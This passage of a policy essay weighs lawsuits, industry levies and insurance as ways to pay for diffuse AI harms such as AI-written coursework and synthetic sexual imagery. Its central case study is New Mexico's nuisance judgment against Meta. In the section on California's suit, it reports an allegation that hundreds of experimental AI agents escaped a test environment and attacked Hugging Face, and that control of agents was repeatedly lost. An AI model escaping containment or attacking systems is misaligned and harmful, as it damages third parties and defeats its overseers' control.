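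Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim in May without a jury. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the harm they caused, but not to shut down or to treat illnesses it did not cause. The judge accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating its platforms as the factory, their content and advertising as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Meta also argued that its services were private and did not affect any public right. The judge answered that the harm spread to schools, hospitals and the police, as smoke spreads through shared air.

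School staff supplied much of the evidence for that spread. Cheryl Coyle, a former primary school principal, testified that she spent school hours "fighting with Instagram" to get help for pupils when she should have been in classrooms or supervising lunch. A state education official said every superintendent in New Mexico had reported social media as a problem. Police also complained about Meta's reports of suspected child abuse. A police commander called most of them "junk tips," and about 75% required a warrant because no human at Meta had reviewed them.

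An expert estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That figure covers all social media. To assess Meta's part, the judge relied on Meta's internal research and on educators who said Instagram caused them more trouble than its rivals. Meta's experts said the research did not definitively establish that social media harms mental health, but he found their approach too narrow. Following *ConAgra*, he held that Meta's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm and that other companies' contributions did not excuse it. New Mexico's poverty and other hardships did not excuse it either, because a wrongdoer is responsible for the harm it causes even when its victims were already vulnerable.

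He also rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, reasoning that the state had sued over the platforms' features, not users' posts. The New Mexico Department of Justice later told legislators that it had built the case on Meta's own conduct, "not content moderation."

In August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, which is meant to undo the nuisance. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening and assessment, $33 million to awareness and prevention, $15 million to referrals and coordination, and $9 million to running and evaluating the programme. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge rejected its proposed 15-year plan because it would have treated harms beyond those that exist today.

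None of the five categories repays Coyle's school for her time. An abatement order covers future measures, and the judge cited *ConAgra* for the rule that a public body suing on the public's behalf cannot recover what it has already spent. Schools may benefit if the fund's programmes reach their pupils. Meta must also set up a portal where staff can report users who seem to be under 13. The order will last five years and includes safeguards for Meta's AI chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

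Meta said it would appeal. Some weeks after the ruling it had not yet filed, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to delay collection, according to New Mexico News Port. It would probably contest the points it lost at trial: whether private platforms can interfere with a public right, whether the research shows causation, and whether Section 230 applies. MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority* reported that the company had also objected to the size of the remedy. The judge found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had created an abatement fund, which gives Meta an argument on appeal.

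If the ruling survives, it will help claimants against AI companies less than one might expect from the headline sums. The nuisance was harm to children, and the strain on schools was one of its consequences. AI-written essays can strain a school without injuring a child. The factory comparison also fits these essays badly, because the judge targeted the side effects of Meta's business and left its output alone. An essay is the output a chatbot's user asked for, so the harm comes from the output itself. The comparison fits abuse of an image tool better, since the company can stop making sexual pictures of real people and continue the rest of its business.

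### School districts in court

More than a thousand school districts have sued social media companies to recover their own costs, saying that addictive products have forced them to spend more on pupils' mental health. Judges have disagreed about whether the law allows such claims. In 2024 a state judge in Los Angeles dismissed a group of them, while a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let most of the districts' negligence claims go ahead.

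Meta has since settled with some districts. Education Week reported that six others, including Tucson in Arizona and Charleston County in South Carolina, are due to go to trial in February 2027. These are bellwether cases, which the parties use to estimate what the remaining claims are worth. A verdict for the six districts would be the best evidence so far that schools can recover damages despite the bar on economic loss, though AI companies could still argue that a district dealing with self-harm differs from one dealing with plagiarism.

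Most states have settled as well. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms in a deal with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. The deal creates no precedent, so New Mexico remains the only place where a court has decided what Meta owes children (Fortune, 2026).

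### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to use the same methods against an AI developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate but coordinated suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it promoted its products as safe, particularly to parents, when it had reason to know otherwise. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a count over the testing of autonomous agents.

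Bernard and Hendrix list the states' examples of harm, which include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The last is the most relevant to classrooms, but it is an injury to the user, and the list does not include schools' spending.

Deception is a convenient legal theory because consumer protection laws commonly let a state seek penalties and court orders without measuring anyone's loss, as New Mexico did. But it fits costs that fall on outsiders poorly. If a developer disclosed that students would use its chatbot to cheat, it would deceive nobody, but universities would still have to hold just as many cheating hearings.

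California's suit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 15 November, deals more directly with harm to outsiders. It rests on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law. The state alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also says the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate containment or monitoring. The state is seeking abatement, an injunction and civil penalties.

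The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, also objects that the public is paying to protect itself. Schools are part of that public because they own computers, but the suit is about cyberattacks, not coursework. And because *ConAgra* is a California decision, even a complete victory on nuisance would not let the state use abatement to recover what public bodies have already spent defending their networks.

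### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

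A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company has to rebut it. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a company cannot reduce what it owes a person depicted in synthetic sexual imagery on the grounds that a user typed the request.

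She could claim only for the kinds of damage the directive covers: death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude pure economic loss, violations of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim on their own. A depicted woman with diagnosed depression might therefore succeed, while one who was humiliated but not ill would fail. A claimant would also have to argue that the image tool was defective, because the recitals say that the content of digital files is not a product.

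A university gets nothing from these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and staff time is not on the list of damage.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national fault rules. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Both institutions and individuals could have used it in claims for any kind of damage that national law already recognised. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

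The withdrawn proposal would have helped claimants prove their cases but would not have given them a new right to compensation. A German university would have gained little from it, since German negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss. A French university might have gained more, because French law has no such general bar, so the harder task would have been proving fault and causation.

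### Proof, expense and delay

A school that sues one chatbot company would have trouble tracing its extra staff hours to that company. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each company according to its share of the market. Market share may not reflect the harm each chatbot company causes, because chatbots, unlike the pills, are not interchangeable. A developer with strict safeguards could have many customers but few who use its chatbot to cheat. Courts have seldom extended *Sindell* beyond products that are nearly identical.

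The developer will also argue that the student chose to cheat, but the law sometimes holds a seller responsible for a customer's foreseeable misconduct. Many US states, for example, make bars liable for injuries caused by drunk customers they should have stopped serving. A public nuisance claim makes proof easier still, because a state can rely on estimates for a whole population, as New Mexico did. The state could compare misconduct cases before and after chatbots arrived, though some of any increase would come from schools checking more closely.

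The expense of suing rules out most individual claims. A university that held 300 extra hearings a year, each taking ten hours of staff time at $60 an hour, would lose $180,000 a year. That would cover little of the cost of a case like New Mexico's, which involved a seven-week jury trial and then a three-week trial before a judge. Supporters of liability reply that claimants can share the expense by joining their cases, as the school districts have, or leave the work to an attorney general. Either approach raises the share of the harm that companies expect to pay for, and in the earlier image-tool example, the firm installed its safeguard only once that share passed one third. But attorneys general choose which cases to bring, and so far they have chosen cases about child safety and cyberattacks.

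New Mexico waited two years and eight months for its judgment. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that thousands of cases have joined the federal litigation over social media since 2022, and that six of the districts are only now approaching trial. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a court could easily rule on a product that nobody uses any more.

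The best reply is that companies respond to the prospect of a judgment as well as to the judgment itself. Meta settled with the other states less than ten days into the trial. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called this proof "that the prospect of paying real money works." But the settlement came four years after the federal cases began, and only after New Mexico had won.

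New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, does not think that courts are enough, even though he won a ruling against Meta. He welcomed the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online, according to KANW (2026).

### Whether the sums deter too much

Large awards could push companies into withdrawing useful products or refusing harmless requests, especially when the sums have little to do with the harm. In a separate privacy case, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the penalty, at up to $5,000 per violation, came to $219 billion before the judge cut it to $25 billion in October 2026. Multiplying a statutory maximum by a count of users and then cutting the result by almost nine tenths is a poor way to set a corrective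 levy.

Biedscheid was more careful in the nuisance case. He acknowledged that Meta's platforms were valuable to many New Mexicans and said he had to abate the harm without making the platforms unworkable or uncompetitive.

Others think the sums deter too little. Meta's $942 million bill for the two phases of that case was under 2% of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and its share price hardly moved. But New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, so the bill comes to roughly $450 per person. At that rate, Meta would owe about $150 billion nationwide, or two and a half years of profit. The other states settled for much less. A spokesperson for Torrez told Searchlight New Mexico that the state had won more than eight times as much per person as it would have received in the joint case. The same conduct cost Meta very different amounts depending on which state sued and whether that state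 held out for a verdict.

A lawsuit also binds only the companies sued. Biedscheid declined to make Meta verify children's ages partly because it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to demand this of one company and not its competitors. An order against a single chatbot company would raise the same objection, and students could still switch to another company's chatbot.

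## The case for a levy on the industry

A levy would require every AI company above some size to pay the government a yearly charge, whereas a court order against one chatbot company leaves its competitors free to carry on. Under a levy, nobody would have to show which company's product wrote a particular essay or made a particular picture.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI. A tax can correct behaviour by making a harmful activity more expensive. It can redistribute money from those who profit from AI to those who bear its costs. It can also pay for the inspectors and auditors needed to enforce AI laws. None of these aims requires proof that a particular company harmed a particular person. Bloomberg Tax's *We Need a ChatGPT Tax to Compensate Society for AI's Blunders* (2023) similarly argued that lawsuits cannot compensate creators whom nobody can identify, so only a tax can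 recover some of the value they produced.

A levy suits diffuse costs, which are hard to trace and seldom worth a lawsuit. The rule against compensating pure economic loss would not matter, because a legislature can spend tax revenue on staff time.

A levy would also be fairly easy to start. Tax offices already collect and audit payments, and companies already employ accountants to handle their taxes. Faivre and Cen add that the United States Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate.

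Two of the three aims have American precedents in tobacco policy. Tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. California raised its tobacco taxes in 2016 and gave part of the proceeds to public programmes, including school lessons on avoiding tobacco.

### Correcting harm and raising money

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for debating which tax to adopt before saying what it is for. Unlike a corrective levy, a revenue levy only raises money, so a company pays the same however many people its product harms.

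In the earlier image-tool example, the firm did not install its 4-cent safeguard when it faced a flat charge of 3 cents a use. The charge also covers only a fifth of the 15 cents of harm. A tax on profits does no better. At 30%, the firm keeps 7 of its 10 cents without the safeguard and 4.2 cents with it.

Now suppose the state charges 8 cents a use for tools without the safeguard and 3 cents for tools with it. The firm makes 2 cents without the safeguard and 3 cents with it, so it installs the safeguard. The state only has to make the gap between the two rates larger than the 4 cents that the safeguard costs, and doesn't need to know that the harm is 15 cents. A regulator can estimate the cost of a filter more easily than the damage done by a humiliating picture. But it could choose the wrong filter, or reward one that works in an inspection and fails in use.

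A corrective levy, one that changes what companies do, has to depend on each company's own conduct. Revising the levy each year to match the total harm would not be enough. Suppose companies split a bill for all AI-assisted cheating in proportion to their revenue, and a company with a fifth of the revenue considers a $10 million safeguard that would save universities $30 million. The company's own share of the bill would fall by only $6 million, so it would not adopt the safeguard.

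### What to charge for

The base of a levy is what it taxes. Faivre and Cen's general rule is that the closer the base is to the harmful activity, the stronger the case for calling the levy a corrective tax.

| Base | What it measures | How a company could avoid it | Whether it rewards care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales of AI products | Relabel products, or sell from abroad | No, unless careful firms pay a lower rate |
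| Tokens | Text that a model reads and writes | Change what counts as a token | No |
| Compute | Computing used to train and run models | Move the computing abroad | No, and safety checks add to the bill |
| Images generated | Output of image tools | Let users run the model on their own computers | Hardly at all |
| Measured incidents | Confirmed cases of harm | Hide where the output came from | Yes |

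Revenue is the easiest tax base to audit, but someone must decide which revenue comes from AI. A search company that adds AI summaries to its results, for example, still earns its money from advertising. Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel AI activities as something else, and suggest taxing companies on any product they advertise as AI. This might also discourage exaggerated advertising.

Language models process text in tokens, small units that are often parts of words. Developers divide text differently, so the same essay can contain more tokens for one model than for another. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports the objection that this variation makes the token a poor legal unit. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a token tax, would charge companies on either their tokens or their revenue, whichever produces more tax.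 He told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that this would stop companies from gaming the definition. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, points out that a fixed charge on each token takes a growing share of the price as tokens get cheaper. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid that.

Compute is a worse match for these costs. Rewriting a company's software with AI can take far more computing than making a fake sexual picture. A tax on compute would also charge a company more for running a second model to check requests for abuse.

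A charge on each image would be the same for a landscape as for a fake nude, so it would be less well targeted than it sounds. If the charge is 3 cents, checking a request costs 4 cents, and one request in 100,000 would do serious harm, a company that checks every request and refuses the harmful one would spend $4,000 on checking to save 3 cents in levy.

Measured incidents are the only base in the table that tracks harm directly. Suppose that a tool has 100 million uses a year and that one use in 100,000 does $15,000 of damage. If a $4 million safeguard cuts the number of incidents from 1,000 to 200, a levy equal to the damage falls from $15 million to $3 million, so the company saves money by adding the safeguard. If only a quarter of the victims report the harm, the levy falls by just $3 million and the safeguard no longer pays for itself, as happened when few victims sued. But a tax office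 that knew the reporting rate could restore the incentive by charging $60,000 for each confirmed case. A court usually cannot make that adjustment when it awards compensation, because it considers only the loss of the person who sued.

The charge would be difficult to administer because someone has to trace each picture to a tool, and companies would have a reason to make that harder. Hotlines, platforms or inspectors would therefore have to count the pictures. Inspectors could also send test requests to each tool and set its rate by how often it complied. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar idea, lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much.

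*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests a refundable deposit. A developer would pay in advance and get the money back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. A product with millions of users could not realistically avoid every problem, so the refund would have to shrink gradually as incidents accumulated.

None of this helps much with coursework, where universities can't reliably count incidents. A levy can still raise money to cover universities' costs, but it probably can't give any one developer a reason to reduce them.

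### Token taxes and payments to creators

Two of the best-developed proposals address problems other than the costs to schools, platforms and bystanders. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want to protect government revenue if AI replaces workers, since about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. They would tax tokens when a consumer buys them and exempt businesses, so that the tax does not build up at each stage of production. They oppose taxes on compute, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

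The proposed token tax would apply to the chatbot subscriptions that students buy for themselves. But a student who practises French conversation would pay as much as one who has the chatbot write an essay of the same length. The exemption for businesses makes sense for raising revenue, but it would also cover a company that uses AI to flood a volunteer project with worthless reports.

Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, propose a levy on AI companies to pay creators whose work the companies used without a licence. In one of their examples, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue pays 5%, or $500 million, to copyright owners. They also calculate that a smaller sum of $5 million, divided among the nearly 200,000 books in one training collection, would come to only about $25 a book. Such a levy would address the illustrator's complaint that a developer copied her pictures,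 but it would not help a school or a woman shown in a fake sexual picture.

Under their design, a company that had licensed all its training material would pay nothing, and one that had licensed much of it would get a discount. A levy to help victims of image abuse could usefully include a similar discount for companies whose tools are harder to use for such abuse.

### Gambling and private copying

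Britain has charged gambling operators a levy since April 2025 to help address the harm gambling causes. The rate ranges from 0.1% to 1.1% of what operators keep after paying out winnings. Online casinos and betting sites pay the top rate, and high-street betting shops pay 0.5%. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The levy replaced voluntary donations, under which some companies had given as little as £1 a year.

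The British government set a higher levy rate for online gambling partly because it associates that sector with more harm. But two online casinos with the same takings pay the same amount, even if one turns away addicts and the other pursues them. The levy therefore mainly raises money, and Britain relies on licence conditions to control how operators behave. The levy also does not repay gamblers or their families for their losses.

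European private copying levies are older and work more like compensation. EU law allows member states to let people copy music and films for their own use if copyright owners receive fair compensation. Most of those states collect it through a charge on blank media and devices. In the early 2020s, France added €14 to the price of a new smartphone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage. Its levy has raised roughly €250 million a year. Three quarters of the money goes to authors, performers and producers, and the rest goes to cultural projects such as festivals and arts education.

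Under a levy on copying devices, nobody checks what each buyer copies. In *Padawan v SGAE* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a state may presume private buyers use their devices to copy, but it required the compensation to reflect the harm to copyright owners. It also ruled out charging for devices that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. An AI levy on the same principle would need an exemption for, say, a hospital that uses a model only to transcribe doctors' notes.

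An American levy on digital recording shows how such a tax can go out of date. Pasquale and Sun explain that a 1992 law made manufacturers and importers of certain digital recorders pay 2% of the wholesale price, up to $8 a device, and set a 3% levy on blank media. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, which copied its music from a computer. People soon did most of their copying on devices outside the levy. A tax that defined its base by today's chatbots could likewise fail to cover the products people use later.

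### Proposals in Congress

According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not pay federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. This helps explain why recent American proposals would tax sales, electricity or shares instead of profits. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe most of these proposals.

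| Sponsor | Charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more, rising with unemployment | Public job programmes |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | A share of data-centre operators' gross receipts | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI's economic effects harm |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres over 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure |
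| Sen. Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50% tax, paid in shares | Dividends to the public, education, health care and housing |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | A tax on technology companies | Mainly workers who lose their jobs |

None of these proposals has become law. Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. Wyden issued only a discussion paper that month, with a draft bill to follow. Kelly proposed his fund in September, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Mollenkamp thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass under Republicans (*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

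Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that newly elected Democrats are preparing a series of AI bills. A tax that passed by a simple majority would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

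None of the published plans for the money sets any aside for schools dealing with AI-written coursework or for people depicted in synthetic sexual imagery. Casar's plan comes closest to helping schools, because its job programmes include education. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists educational institutions among the eligible grant recipients. But the grants are for creating jobs, so a school could not simply claim back the cost of its misconduct hearings. Sanders names education only as one of several general priorities.

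This is because the sponsors are mostly worried about unemployment and data centres. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also had unemployment in mind when he suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. An AI tax could therefore pass and raise billions without helping the people and institutions discussed here. Faivre and Cen warn that tax revenue reaches those who were harmed only if the law reserves it for them.

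### How large a levy would need to be

Handling student misconduct cases in the United States costs $196 million a year, by one estimate that could be wrong by a wide margin. That is about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), which was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal.

The percentage depends on what counts as revenue. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, which would make the rate about 0.3%, but Axios reported in October that this figure included partners' sales in full. OpenAI itself reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion over a year, which would make the rate about 0.5%. The rate would be lower if the charge were spread over the whole industry, and higher if it were limited to sales in the United States.

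Even so, a levy of this size looks affordable. On $50 billion, the top British gambling rate would raise $550 million, and Casar's 3% would raise $1.5 billion, more than seven times the misconduct estimate. Universities' hearings alone would require a heavy tax only if that estimate were far too low. Costs to hotlines, platforms and image victims would add to the bill.

Such a levy would do little to change behaviour. If the company passed on the full 0.4% to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 8 cents, which is too little to stop students from using AI to write essays.

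### Measurement, fairness and escape

Critics of corrective taxes object that nobody can price these harms accurately. Faivre and Cen reply that a government can set the rate somewhat low, to limit the damage from a mistake, and still collect revenue. That is a good defence of a revenue levy but a weaker one of a corrective levy, because a charge that is too low may leave a company better off without the safeguard. The two-rate charge avoids some of this difficulty, but only where a regulator can identify a safeguard that works.

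Careful companies can fairly object to a flat levy because it charges them at the same rate as careless ones. Bornstein and Bedi raise this objection for data centres that run on clean energy, which would pay the same proposed electricity tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest. An image company that blocks sexual pictures of real people could object to a levy on all image tools for the same reason. Discounts would meet the objection where inspectors can verify that a company is careful. Where they can't, supporters have to argue that the whole industry should help pay for the problems that come with it, as careful casinos do in Britain. That is a reasonable argument for funding research or a hotline, but a poor one for making a careful company compensate a competitor's victims.

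A levy might also send business abroad. The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones, because customers would switch to avoid it. The usual answer is to tax sales to domestic customers, wherever the computing takes place. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a surcharge at the point of sale, and Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital services this way. This should work for large companies that want to keep their American or European customers, but anonymous websites that sell fake nudes for cryptocurrency are unlikely to pay the tax.

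Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to tax because there may be no sale. Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys such a model, but only if the company uses it to cut workforce costs. A man who makes sexual pictures of a colleague on his own computer would owe nothing under the bill. A levy on other companies could still pay for help for the colleague, but it would not give him or the model's developer any reason to prevent further cases.

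The most serious objection is that people can treat a charge as permission to do harm. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about being late once they were paying for it. Companies may be less prone to guilt, but Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax violations of rights at all, because a price suggests that some amount of violation is acceptable.

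That objection seems right for synthetic sexual imagery if the levy is the only rule. But a state can combine a levy with other rules, just as drivers pay fuel duty and still lose their licences for dangerous driving. It could require image tools to block sexual pictures of real people, punish companies that ignore the requirement, and charge companies that comply for the harm that gets past their safeguards.

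## The case for relying on insurance

Supporters of insurance think insurers would judge AI risk better than tax offices or courts, because an insurer that charges too little loses its own money. Government officials who set a levy also have to judge how risky each AI company is, but they lose nothing if they get the rate wrong. Supporters expect insurers to charge careless companies more, to refuse those without basic safeguards, and to guarantee that a victim gets paid when the company at fault has no money.

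Advocates of relying on insurance usually cite cyber insurance as an example. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that applicants fill in long questionnaires about their security and pay less if it is good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects other cases in which insurers acted as private regulators. For example, American car insurers tested how well cars withstood crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and insurers later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

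### Liability and first-party cover

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes someone else, and usually the cost of defending the claim. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, as fire insurance does for a homeowner. If a court orders an insured developer to compensate a woman depicted in a fake sexual picture, the developer's insurer pays her, up to the policy's limit. If a school has first-party cover for such incidents, its insurer might pay for a lawyer to get the picture removed, whether or not anyone was at fault.

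Liability insurance does not cover costs that nobody is legally required to pay. Courts seldom make anyone pay for a university's staff time, so a developer's insurer would at most pay the legal fees for getting such a claim dismissed. Trout accepts that regulation by insurance is "largely circumscribed by tort law" and always struggles with diffuse harms. Requiring every AI company to buy liability insurance would not get these costs covered, because it would not change what the companies owe.

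First-party insurance avoids that problem, but the victim has to pay the premium. The university in the earlier example spent $180,000 a year on extra misconduct hearings. In the kinds of insurance that Trout examines, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. Even at 60%, the university would pay $300,000 a year in premiums to get $180,000 back.

Insurance makes more sense for a loss that is rare and large. Suppose a school has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a deepfake incident that would cost it $200,000. Its expected loss is $4,000 a year, and it might sensibly pay a premium of about $6,700 to avoid a sudden bill it couldn't meet. But schools as a group would still bear the whole cost, plus the insurers' expenses, and the company whose tool made the pictures would pay nothing. The school's insurer could try to recover the money from that company, but it would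 normally have no better claim than the school had.

### Risk-based pricing, moral hazard and adverse selection

In the earlier image-tool example, each use brings the firm 10 cents and does 15 cents of expected harm. A safeguard that costs 4 cents a use cuts the expected harm to 3 cents. Suppose the firm is strictly liable and buys full insurance, and ignore the insurer's expenses. An insurer that can check for the safeguard will use risk-based pricing, charging 15 cents a use without the safeguard and 3 cents with it. The firm then loses 5 cents a use without the safeguard and makes 3 cents with it, the same as if it had no insurance.

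An insurer that cannot check whether its customers use the safeguard has to charge them all the same price. If half are careful and half are careless, it has to charge 9 cents a use. At that price the firm makes 1 cent a use without the safeguard and loses 3 cents with it, so it drops the safeguard. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

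The single price also drives careful firms away, a problem known as adverse selection. A firm that keeps the safeguard and pays for its own accidents makes 3 cents a use, more than it would make under any policy the insurer offers. As careful firms leave, the insurer has to raise its price towards 15 cents to cover the careless firms that stay.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. The firm with the image tool would install the safeguard only if it bore more than a third of each loss, the same threshold as when few victims sued. Insurers can also make a safeguard a condition of cover. Some cyber insurers, for example, require a policyholder's employees to confirm their identity in a second way when they log in.

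AI insurers often lack the information this requires. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo on compulsory cover, predicts that they will use rough indicators such as revenue and sector instead. Two developers might then pay the same premium even if only one tests its models thoroughly, and the safer company would subsidise the other. A premium based on revenue gives a company no more reason to be careful than a levy on revenue does. Trout replies that even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's business, so it can discourage companies from releasing products too widely or too soon.

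Liability gives companies an incentive to prevent harm, and accurate insurance pricing only preserves it. Insurance can improve on liability when something has weakened that incentive. A start-up that could never pay a large judgment has little reason to worry about one, and its founders may be overconfident about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. An insurer that would have to pay the claim has good reason to consider the risk.

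### One model, many claims

Insurers depend on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a $20 million reserve is almost always enough. Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and one fault would affect all of them. Each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The average is still $10 million a year, but a $20 million reserve would cover only 2% of the claims in a bad year.

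Thousands of businesses build their products on a few generative AI models, so one AI provider's mistake could cause losses at many companies at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI risks, and found none that publicly offered to cover losses spreading across many insurers at once. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a provider's mistake that affected many.

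Insurers limit how much they pay, which can leave victims without full compensation. In Trout's example, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 because they arose from a single error. People depicted by the same faulty image tool might likewise have to share one limit. If there were 5,000 victims, $5 million would come to $1,000 each, and they would have to seek the rest from the company.

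### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Most older business policies do not mention AI but may still cover losses involving it, which insurers call "silent AI" cover. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy, for example, could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system. Insurers are now removing this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by explicitly covering it.

In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them limit coverage of AI claims. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Leung and colleagues list similar filings by Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and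 Philadelphia. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' withdrawal could hold back the use of AI, and proposes four policies to strengthen the American market for AI insurance.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover injuries to outsiders. The exclusions define generative AI as any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, Insurance News reports. The last category normally includes libel and publications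 that invade someone's privacy, so it is the part of the policy most likely to help a person shown in a fake picture.

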